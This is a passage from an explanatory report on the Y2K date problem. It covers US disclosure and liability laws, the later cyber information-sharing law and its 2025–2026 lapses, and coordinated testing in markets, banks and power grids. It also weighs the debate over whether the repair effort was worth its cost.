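Even companies that disclosed often said little. The SEC staff found Y2K statements in about 98% of the 11,290 investment fund filings they surveyed, but called most of the statements in prospectuses "quite generic". A typical fund acknowledged the problem, said that work was under way and would succeed, and added that it could guarantee nothing. Of the 50 largest fund groups, 82% said they were relying on assurances from their suppliers. These filings did not have the Act's protection in securities lawsuits, so fear of being wrong and ignorance of what suppliers were doing explain the vague language better than legal immunity does.

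Immunity can still make statements less careful, as invented figures for the pump maker show. Suppose that answering the utility would earn it $50,000 in goodwill, but the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and without immunity a wrong answer would cost it $2 million in court. The expected legal cost is $200,000, so the pump maker stays silent. Spending $60,000 on tests would cut the chance of error to 2%, but the tests and the remaining risk would together cost $100,000, still more than the goodwill is worth.

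Now suppose the Act means that only one wrong letter in ten leads to liability. The expected cost of an untested answer falls to $20,000, so the pump maker writes the letter. Testing first would reduce its legal risk by only $16,000, so it doesn't test. The utility now gets an answer, but an untested answer may be worse than none if it persuades the utility not to check the pump itself.

The main safeguard is the maker's liability for the pump. If testing also saved the maker $80,000 in expected losses from failed pumps, it would pay for the tests with or without the Act. This is a good argument for protecting statements while leaving companies liable for failures, as Congress did in 1998. The safeguard is weaker for companies that expect to escape paying for the damage, perhaps because it would bankrupt them or because nobody could trace it to them.

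### Lawsuits over the failures themselves

Business groups wanted more than the 1998 Act provided. FindLaw's analysis called the Act "technical tinkering" with the rules for future lawsuits, and predicted that the National Association of Manufacturers would push for limits on damages in the next session of Congress. The Senate committee worried about a "litigation domino effect". If a date error stopped one supplier from delivering, its customers might be unable to meet their own contracts, and each firm in the chain could end up suing another.

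The 1998 law had dealt with companies' statements about their products. In July 1999, Congress passed the Y2K Act, which limited lawsuits over failures of the products themselves. In most cases, a customer had to give written notice before suing. The supplier then had 30 days to respond and a further 60 to carry out any repair it had offered. A defendant generally had to pay only for its own share of the harm, and the Act capped punitive damages against small businesses. It did not cover claims for injury or death.

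Under the 1999 law, the water utility would have to write to the pump maker and give it a chance to replace the controller. That might get the water running sooner than a lawsuit would. But the law also reduced the maker's cost of failure, which weakened the incentive that the 1998 law had preserved. It probably had little effect on repairs, because it came less than six months before the deadline, when most large firms had already committed their budgets. A similar law passed in 1996 could have done far more harm.

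### From date errors to cyber attacks

The government wanted companies to share information to protect critical infrastructure as well as to prepare for Y2K. In May 1998 Clinton had issued a directive encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres. Members of such a centre report attacks and weaknesses, and its staff pass warnings to the other members. Banks and other financial firms opened one in 1999. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which had led the power industry's Y2K work, went on to run the centre for electricity.

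The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave this kind of exchange a legal basis much like that of the 1998 law. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack comes from, and "defensive measures" against attacks. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections for companies that share this information. They have an antitrust exemption and protection from certain lawsuits, their reports are exempt from freedom of information laws, and they keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for what they share. Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity.

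Sharing is voluntary, as it was in 1998, but companies now share a different kind of information. The pump maker had to discuss a defect in its own product, while a company that reports an attacker's address is mainly describing someone else's misconduct, so it probably needs less persuasion. Congress could let the Y2K protections lapse in 2001 because the date had passed. Attacks have no such end date, yet Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year limit.

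That limit expired on 30 September 2025, and the Act lapsed during a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes that renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. In September, a temporary funding law extended the Act to 11 December 2026.

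At the start of December 2026 the Act was still in force, but it was due to expire within days and had no long-term renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill. The House version would also add a definition of AI. According to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026), Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that might include the defence bill, but negotiators had not yet released a text.

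The lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. In a letter to congressional leaders, 35 business associations argued that the speed of sharing depends on the certainty the Act provides. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that industry groups had also warned in July 2026 that a lapse would put a new Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws at risk. Yet Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 lapse had little effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal.

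Companies that already trusted each other apparently kept sharing, perhaps because they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing, which legal fears would probably affect most. He also said companies were receiving fewer alerts from the federal cybersecurity agency, and blamed cuts to its staff and budget.

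## Repairing and jointly testing banks, markets and power grids

Most American organisations repaired their systems in much the same order, partly because they worked from the same guides. GAO published four between 1997 and 1999, on assessment, contingency planning, testing and the first days of the new year. Federal agencies and other organisations used them widely. Bank regulators set out very similar stages for banks.

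Staff began with an inventory of every system and outside source of data. In the assessment stage, they identified which of these handled dates and which the organisation could not do without. They then made the repairs (renovation), tested them (validation) and put the repaired systems into daily use (implementation). Alongside this work, they made contingency plans in case a system still failed.

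In spring 1999, the American stock exchanges and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulatory body, relied on 362 systems for trading. According to the SEC, they had 258 ready for 2000 and were repairing 61, replacing 25 and retiring 18. They had left much of the work on their 871 less important systems for later, and were still fixing 483 of them.

Setting priorities like this was harder where senior leaders would not accept any risk. The National Academies study of the Air Force describes a manager who had to spend a week recertifying a system after a minor change, even though he had told his superior that the change had almost no chance of causing a date error. Backup plans got less attention. Some Air Force units could not find theirs when visitors asked, and most plans amounted to using pen and paper.

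### Four digits or a window

Programmers had two main ways to repair a two-digit year. One was to expand it to four digits, which solved the problem for good but required changing every file, screen and program that used the date. Anyone who received the files also had to be ready for the longer format.

The alternative, called windowing, left the stored data alone and changed how programs interpreted it. With a pivot of 30, a program reads the digits 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This was usually quicker and cheaper, and it worked well for records such as invoices, whose dates fall within a few years of each other. It worked badly for birth dates, because the program would read 1925 as 2025 and, in 2000, calculate the person's age as −25. It also failed for long contracts, such as a 30-year mortgage signed in January 2000, which would appear to end in 1930. Windowing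 only postpones the problem, because a program that still uses this pivot in 2030 will read the current year as 1930.

Two firms could each choose a pivot that suited their own records and still misread each other's data:

| Stored year | Pivot of 30 | Pivot of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 35 | 1935 | 2035 |
| 60 | 1960 | 1960 |

If a broker with a pivot of 50 sends a bank with a pivot of 30 the record of a bond that matures in 2035, the bank's system will read the maturity year as 1935. Both systems might have passed every test their owners ran.

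An organization could protect itself by converting dates as they arrived. The SEC had 24 incoming data feeds that needed repair, and planned to use a converter for any whose sender would not be ready by August 1999. But a converter works only if the recipient knows how the sender writes and interprets dates.

### Advancing the clock

The basic test was to set a computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch what happened. The exchanges and clearing agencies, which settle trades, did this on separate test equipment. Careful testers also tried 29 February 2000, because some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, unlike 1900. GAO reported that Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, did not recognise the date and was down for about ten hours.

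Clock tests could easily miss faults at the links between firms. When a firm moved its clock forward, its partners' clocks still showed 1999, so it could not exchange realistic data with them. It had to test with sample data that it wrote from its own assumptions about what partners would send. If those assumptions were wrong, the system could pass the test and still fail in January. In the bond example, the bank would probably have tested its system with dates that fitted its own window.

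A single fault could also cause harm through several connected systems. GAO reported that ten minutes after midnight Greenwich time, a weather display system that a contractor maintained for the FAA began sending data dated 2010. The system rejected data from the National Weather Service and failed to update information for 13 stations that served pilots. Before the new year, Koskinen had told Congress that some federal systems malfunctioned when the government's 2000 budget year began in October 1999, even though they had been repaired and tested (International Information Programs).

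Firms therefore needed to set their clocks forward at the same time. The simplest joint test was a point-to-point test between two organisations. A firm could then test with several partners at once and eventually with its whole industry. Testing lagged behind repairs. Among a group of large brokers that reported to the SEC in spring 1999, 56% had finished carrying out their repair plans, but only 29% had finished internal testing and 14% point-to-point testing.

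### The market-wide securities tests

The Securities Industry Association (SIA), the brokers' trade group, held a Y2K trial run in 1998 with 29 firms and 12 exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *SIA Conducts Tests In Preparation For Year 2000*. WatersTechnology's *SIA Presents Results From Y2K Tests* reported that some trades went to the wrong regional exchange, some screens still showed 1999, and the systems mixed up some stock symbols. The SIA left out foreign firms and markets, although many analysts were more worried about those than about American ones, according to CBS News.

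The full test took place over six weekends in March and April 1999. The SEC counted more than 350 participating clearing brokers, which settle trades for themselves and for smaller brokers. The exchanges, clearing agencies, 62 families of mutual funds and major communications suppliers also took part. On the first four weekends, participants traded as if it were 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then 3 January 2000, the first business day of the new year. The last two weekends simulated 4 January for mutual funds and 22 January for options about to expire.

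Participants followed scripts to process invented trades from the first order to final settlement, then compared the results with the expected ones. Many scripts required a firm to exchange data with an assigned "buddy firm". No broker could have run these tests alone, because settling a trade requires a buyer, a seller and a clearing agency whose systems all use the same date.

About 97.4% of the expected results came out right, though the SEC published two slightly different accounts. In April, the SEC (1999) announced that more than 97% of almost 260,000 expected results were correct. Its July staff report gave over 260,000 successes and 6,868 failures. The April version is probably correct, because the Journal of Accountancy gives the SIA's total as 259,654 expected results.

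Data entry mistakes and other problems unrelated to 2000 caused the vast majority of the failures. The test revealed four date errors, which affected about 50 results (0.02%). Some reports showed the year 1900, according to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999). None of the errors occurred on the day that simulated 3 January, and the SIA said that firms had fixed them all promptly.

This is good evidence that the largest firms had repaired their systems well. It is much weaker evidence of how common date errors had been, because those firms had to have their critical systems ready before the test. It also provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller brokers that did not take part. A separate test of the New York Stock Exchange's bond trading system in February found two date errors, even though only 29 firms took part.

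The test cost more than $100 million, or over $25 million for each date error it found. The participants appear to have paid for it, as well as for their own repairs. The exchanges and NASD expected to spend about $87 million on Y2K between 1996 and 2000, and the clearing agencies about $77 million.

Besides finding errors, the test showed firms whether their partners' systems worked. A broker that had seen its partners settle trades dated January 2000 had much better reason to trust them than one that had only read their assurances. Most large firms had already paid for their repairs by then, so the test came too late to solve the assurance problem described earlier. But it may have kept firms from refusing to trade with each other as the new year approached.

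The SIA could not force anyone to take part, but the SEC approved rules that let the exchanges and NASD require their members to test and report. NASD used its authority to make clearing brokers test with the smaller brokers that depended on them. From June 1999 to March 2000, the SEC also suspended new rules that would require major reprogramming, which helped firms avoid altering systems they had just tested.

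Firms could be slow to respond even when a test was mandatory. S.W.I.F.T., the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, began a compulsory test programme in August 1998. By January 1999, only 23% of its customers had connected to the test system and 2% had sent the required confirmations, though they had until the end of July to finish.

### Examining the banks

Bank regulators had much more power than the SIA. Five federal agencies supervised banks, savings institutions and credit unions, and their joint council issued Y2K guidelines shortly after the senators' letters of early 1997. Examiners then rated each institution's preparations as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory.

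The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, told its examiners that they should generally give a bank the worst rating, unsatisfactory, for any of three failings. These were missing the 30 June 1999 deadline for testing critical systems by more than 30 days, not having begun to plan how to resume business after a failure, and seriously flawed assessment of whether major customers were ready. The rule on customers made banks look beyond their own repairs, because a bank whose computers worked could still lose money if its borrowers' systems failed and they could not repay their loans.

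In October 1998, the agencies issued Y2K standards under a law on bank safety and soundness, and adopted them in final form a year later (FDIC (1999)). Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations* notes that a regulator could now require a bank with inadequate preparations to submit an acceptable plan for correcting them. The Federal Reserve soon imposed strict requirements on two banks and published the details. The FDIC drafted standard wording for its orders so that it could issue them quickly.

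Regulators became tougher as the deadline approached. In American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades*, FDIC chairman Donna Tanoue said her agency would issue formal orders against every bank it supervised that was rated below satisfactory. It had generally used milder measures before. The Federal Reserve planned to monitor its own weak banks every month. Readiness grades had dropped slightly, which is some evidence that examiners were willing to mark banks down when they fell behind.

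By the middle of 1999, only 89 institutions were rated below satisfactory, all under enforcement actions, according to American Banker's *Feds Say 99% of Institutions Are Up to Speed on Y2K Switch*. Most were small. Banks with the worst rating had average assets of $47 million, compared with $630 million for those rated satisfactory, though a few giant banks must have raised the second figure considerably. In September, the five agencies announced that 99.7% of institutions were satisfactory (OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress* (1999)).

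Banks paid for their own repairs and for most of the cost of the examinations, through the fees and insurance premiums that fund most of the agencies that examined them. Regulators kept individual ratings confidential, although some formal orders were public. They published totals, so depositors could learn that almost all banks were ready but not how a particular bank was rated.

Examiners could check a bank's plans and test records, but finding faults in payments between banks required sending test payments. From mid-1998, the Federal Reserve let banks test with Fedwire, its system for large payments. It also planned a test of payments between countries for June 1999. Many small banks relied on outside companies to run their software. Regulators sometimes let these banks use results from tests the companies had run with other customers, though each bank was still responsible for its own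 readiness.

### The electricity drills

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) set technical standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) describes it as a voluntary organisation of ten regional councils that covered nearly every major producer and carrier of electricity. The Department of Energy asked NERC to assess the industry's Year 2000 readiness and report the results.

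NERC could not punish utilities that refused to answer its Y2K survey. Its Y2K coordinator, Gerry Cauley, promised to publish the names of the companies that took part (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Analysis*). NERC later did so, and said it would also list the companies that had not taken part (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest*). About 98% of the organisations that supplied and delivered electricity took part in the November 1998 survey.

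The survey found that utilities had completed an average of 44% of their repairs and testing, and that almost half did not expect to be ready by the industry's target of June 1999. Yet in August, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) announced that more than 99% of critical elements were ready. The two figures measure different things, since the survey average gives a small, late utility as much weight as a large one. The remaining work may also have been easier than the 44% figure suggests. NERC reported that fewer than 3% of critical components had date faults, which mostly caused nuisances such as wrong date displays, so much of the work was probably checking equipment that needed no repair.

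Utilities could not easily copy the brokers' method. A failed simulated trade harmed nobody, but advancing every clock on a working grid would have put customers at risk. Each of the continent's three grids operates as a single machine, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put it, and operators must constantly match generation to demand. Utilities therefore tested their own equipment separately and used joint drills to practise running the system without their normal communications.

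About 200 major utilities took part in the drill on 9 April 1999, according to AEP (1999), a large Ohio utility. *Testing backup communication systems between operators* (Donelan, 1999), a message to a mailing list for internet engineers, summarised NERC's findings. Around 2,000 staff and 22 regional coordinators had to exchange information over backup radios and telephones. Some emergency phone numbers were wrong, some radios did not reach far enough, and a few backup systems did not work at all. The channels also became congested, so NERC concluded that utilities needed rules about whose messages went first.

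The second drill, on the night of 8 September, was a full dress rehearsal. NERC chose the date because some old programs used 9999 as an end-of-file code, and people had speculated that these programs might stop on 9/9/99. No utility reported that problem. Kentucky Living's *Passing The Y2k Test* (1999), using NERC figures, reported that 15,000 employees, 400 to 500 utilities and more than 1,000 power plants and substations took part. AEP (1999) brought in 200 extra workers and ran ten scenarios. In one, it simulated a loss of communications at its main control room, and staff at a backup centre had to record information from power plants by hand. The company found minor communications problems and planned to correct them before the new year.

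The drills found no date errors because their organisers had not designed them to. They did reveal weaknesses that a utility working alone would probably have missed. For example, a radio channel can work in one company's test but become useless when all its neighbours need it too. A wrong phone number is easy to correct, but it could have left operators unable to reach each other during a real emergency.

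The Y2K programme shows that a voluntary body could achieve a lot with a fixed deadline and close public attention. Still, after the power failures of summer 1999, a study team for the U.S. Department of Energy (2000) concluded that voluntary compliance with reliability standards was no longer adequate and called for mandatory standards.

### Whether the tests were too friendly

The SIA and NERC were both assessing their own members, who had good reason to want reassuring headlines. The SEC took the SIA's word that firms had fixed the four date errors. GAO did not check the accuracy of NERC's survey, because there were too many responses and GAO had limited access to the underlying data. Donelan remarked, "As usual, they report the test was successful", before listing faults from the April drill.

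Even so, a failure was harder to hide in a joint test than in a questionnaire. If a broker's system sent a trade with the wrong date, its buddy firm or the clearing agency might well notice, and both would want the fault fixed because they would have to deal with that broker in January. The scripts were a more serious weakness, because a test could find errors only in the kinds of transaction its organisers had thought to include.

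Brokers faced some outside checks besides the accountants' reviews. SEC examiners visited 29 medium and large brokers in 1998, and in 1999 they compared brokers' Y2K forms with the records behind them. NASD followed up on suspicious forms with more than 254 telephone interviews and 30 visits. The New York Stock Exchange chose 26 members for intensive monitoring. NASD and the exchange were membership bodies, but the SEC inspected their Y2K programmes too, and they adopted all of its recommendations.

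In the electricity industry, outside checking was strongest at nuclear plants. Miraglia (1999), in *Year 2000 Readiness of Nuclear Power Plants*, told the Senate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspected all 103 reactors. In September 1999, the NRC reported that only 75 were fully ready, but that all had resolved date problems that could affect a safe shutdown (GAO, 1999). Audits still had limits, and a computer problem at the Indian Point 2 plant in New York raised doubts about them. The NRC called the problem isolated and replied that the plant's Y2K programme had undergone three industry audits and an NRC review.

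The rest of the electricity industry had less outside scrutiny. Apart from the selected audits Koskinen had cited, most figures came from the companies. GAO wanted state regulators to make every utility publish its readiness, its expected completion date and a version of its backup plans. NERC's August report named 251 organisations that met its standard, but most were transmission line operators and suppliers to the grid, so customers of a small local distributor might not find it listed.

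The continued supply of power in January 2000 is weak evidence that utilities had reported their progress honestly. If most date faults in power equipment only displayed a wrong date, a utility could have exaggerated its progress without customers noticing. The examiners' ratings of banks deserve more trust, because examiners did not work for the banks and could punish those that fell behind.

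## Countries that prepared less, and whether the effort was needed

Essential services in the United States kept running in January 2000, after two years of presidential attention, bank examinations and market-wide tests. They also kept running in Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Many small firms had done nothing, and few reported trouble. If late or careless preparation led to much the same result, most of the effort elsewhere may have been unnecessary.

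Quiggin (2004), an Australian economist who had mocked the Y2K scare in newspaper columns during 1999, set out this objection in detail in *The Y2K scare*. He accepted that the repairs had prevented some minor problems, but concluded that most spending specifically on Y2K was a waste. In his view, organisations should have repaired the few systems they could not do without and used "fix on failure" for the rest. This means leaving a possible fault alone until it causes trouble, which is how most organisations treat most software bugs.

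Quiggin also explained why so few managers chose to wait. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the money saved and much of the blame if a system failed, while one who repaired everything risked little, because a January without failures would look like success. American courts made the imbalance worse, since jurors tend to be hard on companies that knowingly ignore a small risk. By his account, the 1998 disclosure law had preserved an incentive to repair that was already too strong.

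### Italy, South Korea and small organisations

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Months before the new year, the head of the Italian effort estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November 1999, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Australia's finance ministry was less worried. It was puzzled to see Germany and Japan rated as high risks and thought that a loss of confidence was the greatest immediate threat, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

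The most useful spending figures come from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small body that helped governments share information. The Center divided spending estimates from IDC, a market research firm, by the number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for the number of computer systems. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a British software engineer, reproduces part of this calculation.

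| Country | Y2K spending, 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On these figures, Italy spent half as much per line as the United States. The gap was probably wider, because they appear to cover only 1999. IDC put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the United States spent closer to eight times as much per line.

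The evidence about South Korea is weaker. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions while similar companies with similar equipment in Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. An article in The Conversation also names South Korea and Russia as countries that did little. Neither gives a figure for Korean spending. Anderson relied on what his contacts told him, and Korean firms may have caught up later.

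South Korea and Italy both had failures. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and about 900 South Korean families lost their heating. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999. Japan has the longest entry in the list of foreign incidents compiled by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, but this probably has more to do with how Japan reported incidents than with how well it repaired its systems.

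Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had better evidence about small organisations, which he published three weeks before the date change. Cambridge University has more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, some of which treat patients, run hazardous equipment or house students. They listed their systems, then tested the critical ones or asked suppliers about them. None of the faults they found would have seriously harmed the university's work, even if staff had ignored them until January. Most could be fixed just by resetting the date manually.

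He concluded that the typical small business owner was acting rationally by doing nothing. He had changed his mind since 1996, when fear of Y2K helped persuade him to buy a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well. However, some of Cambridge's major scientific equipment did need software patches, which the manufacturers had delivered in time, so his survey does not show that Cambridge could have managed without any repairs.

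### What the work cost

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on Y2K, estimated $150 billion to $225 billion, compared with IDC's $134 billion.

The global figures are even less certain. Koskinen told the State Department that $200 billion was the most realistic estimate, but he got it by assuming that the United States accounted for about half of the world's spending. IDC estimated $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion and concedes that the evidence for it is poor.

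These estimates were not made using a common method. Many organisations multiplied their lines of code by a price such as $1, although the actual price per line changed greatly between 1996 and 1999. They also had to decide how to count replacements. Suppose a company bought a $10 million payroll system in 1998 instead of 2000 because the old one had date errors. It might report $10 million of Y2K spending, but at 5% interest, buying two years early cost it only about $0.9 million.

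Replacements of this kind were common, so much of the money bought equipment organisations would soon have needed anyway. Quiggin himself suspected that the official Australian total of A$12 billion was too high. It is therefore hard to say how much was wasted. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the share of repair money that was well spent at 99%, but this is a guess, and the column gives no data either.

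### What people could have known in 1999

Embedded chips, the small processors built into machines, caused much of the alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. The Senate committee reported that an analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, or 10 chips in every million.

Koskinen told the State Department that most chips turned out not to use the date, although the control systems connected to them sometimes did. For example, the chips in airport runway lights worked in any year, but the system that set the lights' cycle needed the correct date. Engineers could therefore leave the lights alone and check only the control system.

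The early and late estimates may not have counted the same things. A British government report cited by Thomas found that about 5% of embedded systems failed Y2K tests in 1997, but a device might fail such a test just by displaying the wrong year. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had faults, so roughly three controllers, or 0.4% of the total, were faulty. That rate is 400 times the final estimate for chips in general. Kraft considered all of its controllers critical because a fault could leave food undercooked.

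Quiggin thought people could have ruled out Y2K problems in most embedded systems by reasoning alone. He argued that if changing a device's battery resets its clock, the designer cannot have made the device depend on the correct date. This argument is convincing for a microwave oven, but less so for a factory controller that schedules tasks by date.

Quiggin also argued that experience during 1999 should have settled the matter. Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur that year and nearly twice as many, 65%, from 1 January 2000 onwards. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

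That conclusion is too strong. If one critical failure had been expected in 1999, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing none that year, and Gartner's ratio would predict about two for 2000. The financial programs that processed future dates and failed early were also different from the control systems that might fail at midnight. But two critical failures would be far from a general breakdown, so his reasoning still counted against the worst forecasts.

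### Why the late starters came through

Defenders of the effort have offered several explanations for the good results in places that prepared late. In some of these explanations, cooperation helped, while others suggest only that the danger was smaller than feared.

One explanation is that late starters reused work that others had finished. In 1996, repairing a line of business mainframe code cost $1 to $2, and forecasters expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. But according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, automated tools cut it to a few cents. An accounting program with 300,000 lines would have cost at least $300,000 to repair in 1996, but $9,000 at three cents a line. Late starters could also skip checking equipment that others had already found to be safe.

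Quiggin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia should not have waited, as Italy did. But waiting saved money only because others had gone first. Koskinen believed that the big banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. Cooperation matters more in this explanation than in any of the others, because the savings depended partly on people publishing what they had learned. Even without encouragement from governments, though, software companies would have developed repair tools to sell.

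Suppliers also repaired their products for customers worldwide. The Conversation argues that their patches protected people who had not prepared, and the Senate committee thought multinational companies had improved readiness in the countries where they operated. Visa found that about 10% of card machines rejected cards that expired after 1999. It asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards, and later prepared to charge banks every month until their machines worked, which could have helped even a shopkeeper in Italy who knew nothing about Y2K.

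Italy's quiet start to 2000 therefore does not show that repairs were unnecessary. But supplier repairs are little evidence that government coordination was needed, since Visa could put pressure on its member banks and software companies fix their own products as part of ordinary business.

Some operators set their clocks back. If they chose 1972, the weekdays and leap day matched those of 2000, and the machine could work normally as long as nobody needed the correct year. The Senate committee cited an Iraqi oil pipeline system as an example, and believed that most fixes outside the United States were of this kind. Operators could set a clock back without help from a partner or a national council. The method works best on isolated equipment, because a machine set to 1972 sends wrong dates to every system connected to it.

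Koskinen also pointed out that many power and telephone systems in developing countries were analog, with gauges instead of digital readouts, so they had few date errors to repair. Quiggin accepts that this explanation is plausible for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced users tend to keep older programs, which should have had more date errors. Low automation probably explains some of the good results in poorer countries, but it only means they faced less danger.

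Another possibility is that failures went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, had reported no incidents on the Center's website, although news services had reported incidents in some of them. The committee's own list includes computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France. These figures don't show that Britain's Y2K campaign accounts for the difference, because they cover different kinds of firms and the committee could not verify them.

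The final report of Koskinen's Council, which Quiggin quotes, cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had Y2K glitches before the new year. The public noticed almost none of them. These glitches undermine the claim that nothing happened, but they also support Quiggin's argument, because firms that dealt with a fault before customers noticed had fixed it on failure.

Many organisations in late-starting countries also prepared for the new year by keeping extra staff on standby, which made it much easier to fix faults as they appeared, or by switching to manual operation. The Senate committee thought these measures may have prevented further failures.

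### Faults found in tests and after midnight

Thomas ran the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years and later audited the programme of Britain's air traffic service. He knew the work first-hand, but he also had a reason to defend it.

He gives examples of faults that engineers found before 2000. A Swedish nuclear utility moved its reactor computers' clocks forward in mid-1998, and the reactor shut down. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When Chrysler tested a car assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Koskinen added that Los Angeles County expected that, without repairs, about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped and it could not have paid staff or benefits.

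Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, dismissed reports of failed tests as anecdotes and considered the good results in unprepared countries clear evidence that people had overstated the risk. He has a point about the anecdotes, because nobody tested a random sample of systems and Thomas took many of his examples from press reports. But several of those examples identify the organisation, the system and what went wrong. A missile that would not fire was a serious fault, regardless of how less prepared countries such as Italy fared.

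The Swedish reactor partly supports both sides. Quiggin argued that designers of critical systems make them fail safely, and shutting down is the safe response for a reactor. But if several reactors shut down on the same winter night, a country could run short of power. Fix on failure also takes longer when many systems fail at once. If a supplier has ten engineers who can each repair two customers' systems a day, 20 failures take one day to fix and 2,000 take 100 days.

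Some date errors caused harm before anyone knew about them. Nine British hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN in their pathology laboratories, and from January 2000 it got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong when assessing the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told that they did not need further tests. The error went undetected until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. A policy of fixing the program once it failed would have come too late for these women.

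Repairs caused failures too. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a small amount of data from five satellites. The Senate committee also reported that the telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because its Y2K software update had filled the government listings with errors.

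Thomas's list of failures after midnight, which includes 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, should be read with some caution. The Senate committee recorded only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American nuclear plants and problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones. It did report that a system failure at a Ukrainian plant had cut power generation by 45%, but it could not confirm that date errors had caused the incidents it collected.

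Sharing information about an earlier failure saved millions of dollars, without any government involvement. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, a control program at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got 0. The program could handle only positive numbers, so it shut down the plant and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control.

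### The International Y2K Cooperation Center

Spreading such warnings between countries was harder. In December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations (UN) meeting on Y2K, and Koskinen later said that probably half of the delegates were not sure why they were there. The delegates wanted a body to coordinate their work, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 with money from the World Bank. It worked under UN auspices but was not formally part of the UN or the World Bank, which spared it some bureaucratic delay.

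The Center sent bulletins to more than 400 contacts in over 170 countries about every ten days and organised 45 regional conferences. Around the new year, 159 countries used its website to report whether their services were working. The Center had no power over any of these countries, and in its final report it acknowledges that it did not solve the problem but made other people's work more efficient. Bosch, one of four independent reviewers of that report, notes in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* that governments cooperated on Y2K despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir.

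One of the report's 18 lessons is that people close to a system usually know its condition best. National coordinators predicted the outcome more accurately than outside experts, many of whom assumed that officials were exaggerating their progress. For example, Finland's gas company, which depended entirely on Russian gas, correctly dismissed fears that supplies would fail.

However, almost any optimistic forecast would have looked accurate in January 2000, so the accuracy of the coordinators' forecasts is weak evidence that they had been candid. The 32 reports of no incidents are a reason for doubt, because even officials who described their readiness honestly beforehand may have had little interest in publicising small failures afterwards.

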